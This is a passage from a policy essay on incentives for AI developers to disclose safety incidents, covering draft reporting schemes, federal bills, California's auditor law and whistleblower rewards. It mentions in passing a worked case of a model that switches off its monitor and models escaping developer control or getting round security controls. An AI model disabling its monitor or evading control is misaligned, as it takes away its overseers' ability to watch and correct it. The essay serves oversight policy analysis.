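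SAFE's backers cite NASA's aviation reporting system as a model, but SAFE has no formal safe harbour like the waiver that attracts pilots. Members would also have to preserve prompts and records of what their agents did, which a plaintiff might later demand. An Nvidia security executive told Axios there had been "very little pushback", but OpenAI and Anthropic do not belong to the alliance behind the draft, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

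### Mandatory reports and the federal bills

A mandate covers companies that would never volunteer, but it can produce reports with little detail. A developer under threat of a fine may have its lawyers cut the report down to the few facts the form requires. Short deadlines can make this worse. The Frontier Model Forum warns that reports will be unreliable if the deadline assumes the developer has already found the root cause. The EU's code and the SAFE draft partly solve this with staged deadlines, under which developers send a notice first and an explanation later.

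Anthropic has given members of Congress a draft bill, described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), that would require major safety incidents to be reported to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators registered with the department would regularly review each large developer and have 72 hours to report any "imminent enumerated risk". The department could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a near-term risk of harm on the scale set in California's law. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

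In the worked case, the evaluators would make detection more likely and the limit on blocking models would reduce the expected cost of delay, so developers would have more reason to report. But a model that switched off its monitor without putting anyone in imminent danger might fall below the evaluators' threshold. The bill would also override some state laws on incident reporting, which might leave developers with fewer duties in some states. The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* quotes the company calling its proposals "sensible policies", but Anthropic is one of the companies they would regulate.

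The rival proposals differ in how much they rely on existing state law. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI's June blueprint would turn the California, New York and Illinois laws into a federal standard. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan have drafted a bipartisan Great American AI Act. ARI wants federal minimum standards for developers' safety plans. OpenAI's later request for written notice when a model gets round security controls may matter most for disclosure, since it appears to cover the developer in the worked case even though nobody was hurt.

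For now, federal policy relies on voluntary measures. In September, six companies signed a White House commitment that focuses on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said developers "must immediately disclose" incidents, and officials began designing a process for reporting them, according to Hoefer. Neither step defines a penalty or promises a discount, which a developer would need to calculate whether to disclose.

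California has moved to improve the supply of auditors. Governor Newsom approved SB 813 on 9 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The law creates a framework for independent verification organisations, which would assess AI models and their safeguards (ISE Magazine, *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*). According to an earlier California Assembly analysis, a state agency would designate auditors that had demonstrated expertise. The effect on detection will depend on how many developers hire these auditors and how much the auditors can see.

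### Paying insiders

An employee who has read an AI developer's logs can expose a behaviour that no outsider could find. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) propose an office that would receive tips about AI developers, protect informants and pay them a share of any penalty. They drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, covering 15 industries between 1978 and 2020.

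At least 87% of these whistleblowers seemed to have a moral motive, while 27% had a financial one. Only four had used a legal process that could have paid them, so the 27% figure is weak evidence about whether rewards work. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, and at least 40% had doubted that anyone would act on their report. Beri and Baker acknowledge that the sample leaves out people who stayed silent and favours famous cases. It is therefore better evidence of what happens to whistleblowers than of what would persuade more people to come forward.

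Beri and Baker suggest paying a larger share of penalties than the SEC's 10% to 30%, because AI staff may sacrifice very lucrative careers. A larger share would not help much under current American law. California's maximum fine is $1 million, so a 30% share would be at most $300,000. If the behaviour broke no law, there would be no penalty to share. A fixed payment from public funds would avoid this problem, but officials would have to decide what a warning was worth.

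Rewards could also spread dangerous information. An employee hoping to prove a claim might copy details of a cyberattack method, or even part of a model, and give them to a lawyer with poor security. The SEC's informants rarely hold evidence that could cause a catastrophe if it leaked. Beri and Baker recommend strong cybersecurity at the whistleblower office, but that protects information only once it arrives there. The office could pay informants for telling investigators where to look, but refuse to reward unnecessary copying.

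### Which combination does the evidence favour?

The evidence favours improving detection first and adding leniency afterwards. Polluting plants disclosed more after inspections, and larger rewards brought in more useful tips. A company that doesn't expect to be caught has little reason to confess, even if it is offered leniency.

For AI, this means requiring developers to keep logs, giving auditors access to them, and protecting employees who come forward. Developers would send a short notice of any control incident, even a harmless one. Those that found the problem themselves, reported it promptly and let an auditor confirm the fix would pay no penalty. Those that had failed to look for problems would pay as much as those that had hidden them. A separate body with no power to punish could collect reports of less serious precursor events, as NASA does in aviation. Nobody has tested this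 combination on AI developers, so the case for it rests on experience in other industries and on invented figures.

Disclosing dangerous AI behaviour also differs from disclosing bribery in ways that better incentives can't change. As with a missed aircraft inspection, the danger may remain after the report. The behaviour may reappear in the next version of the model or in a competitor's, so the authority needs the information within days, even from a developer that did nothing wrong.

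A developer weighing only its own losses would also give too little weight to the worst outcomes, because it can lose no more than everything it owns. An AI catastrophe could cost far more than that. A bribe may do more damage than the company pays for, but the damage is rarely many times what the company is worth. However carefully an authority set the discount for reporting, the developer would still underweight the worst outcomes.
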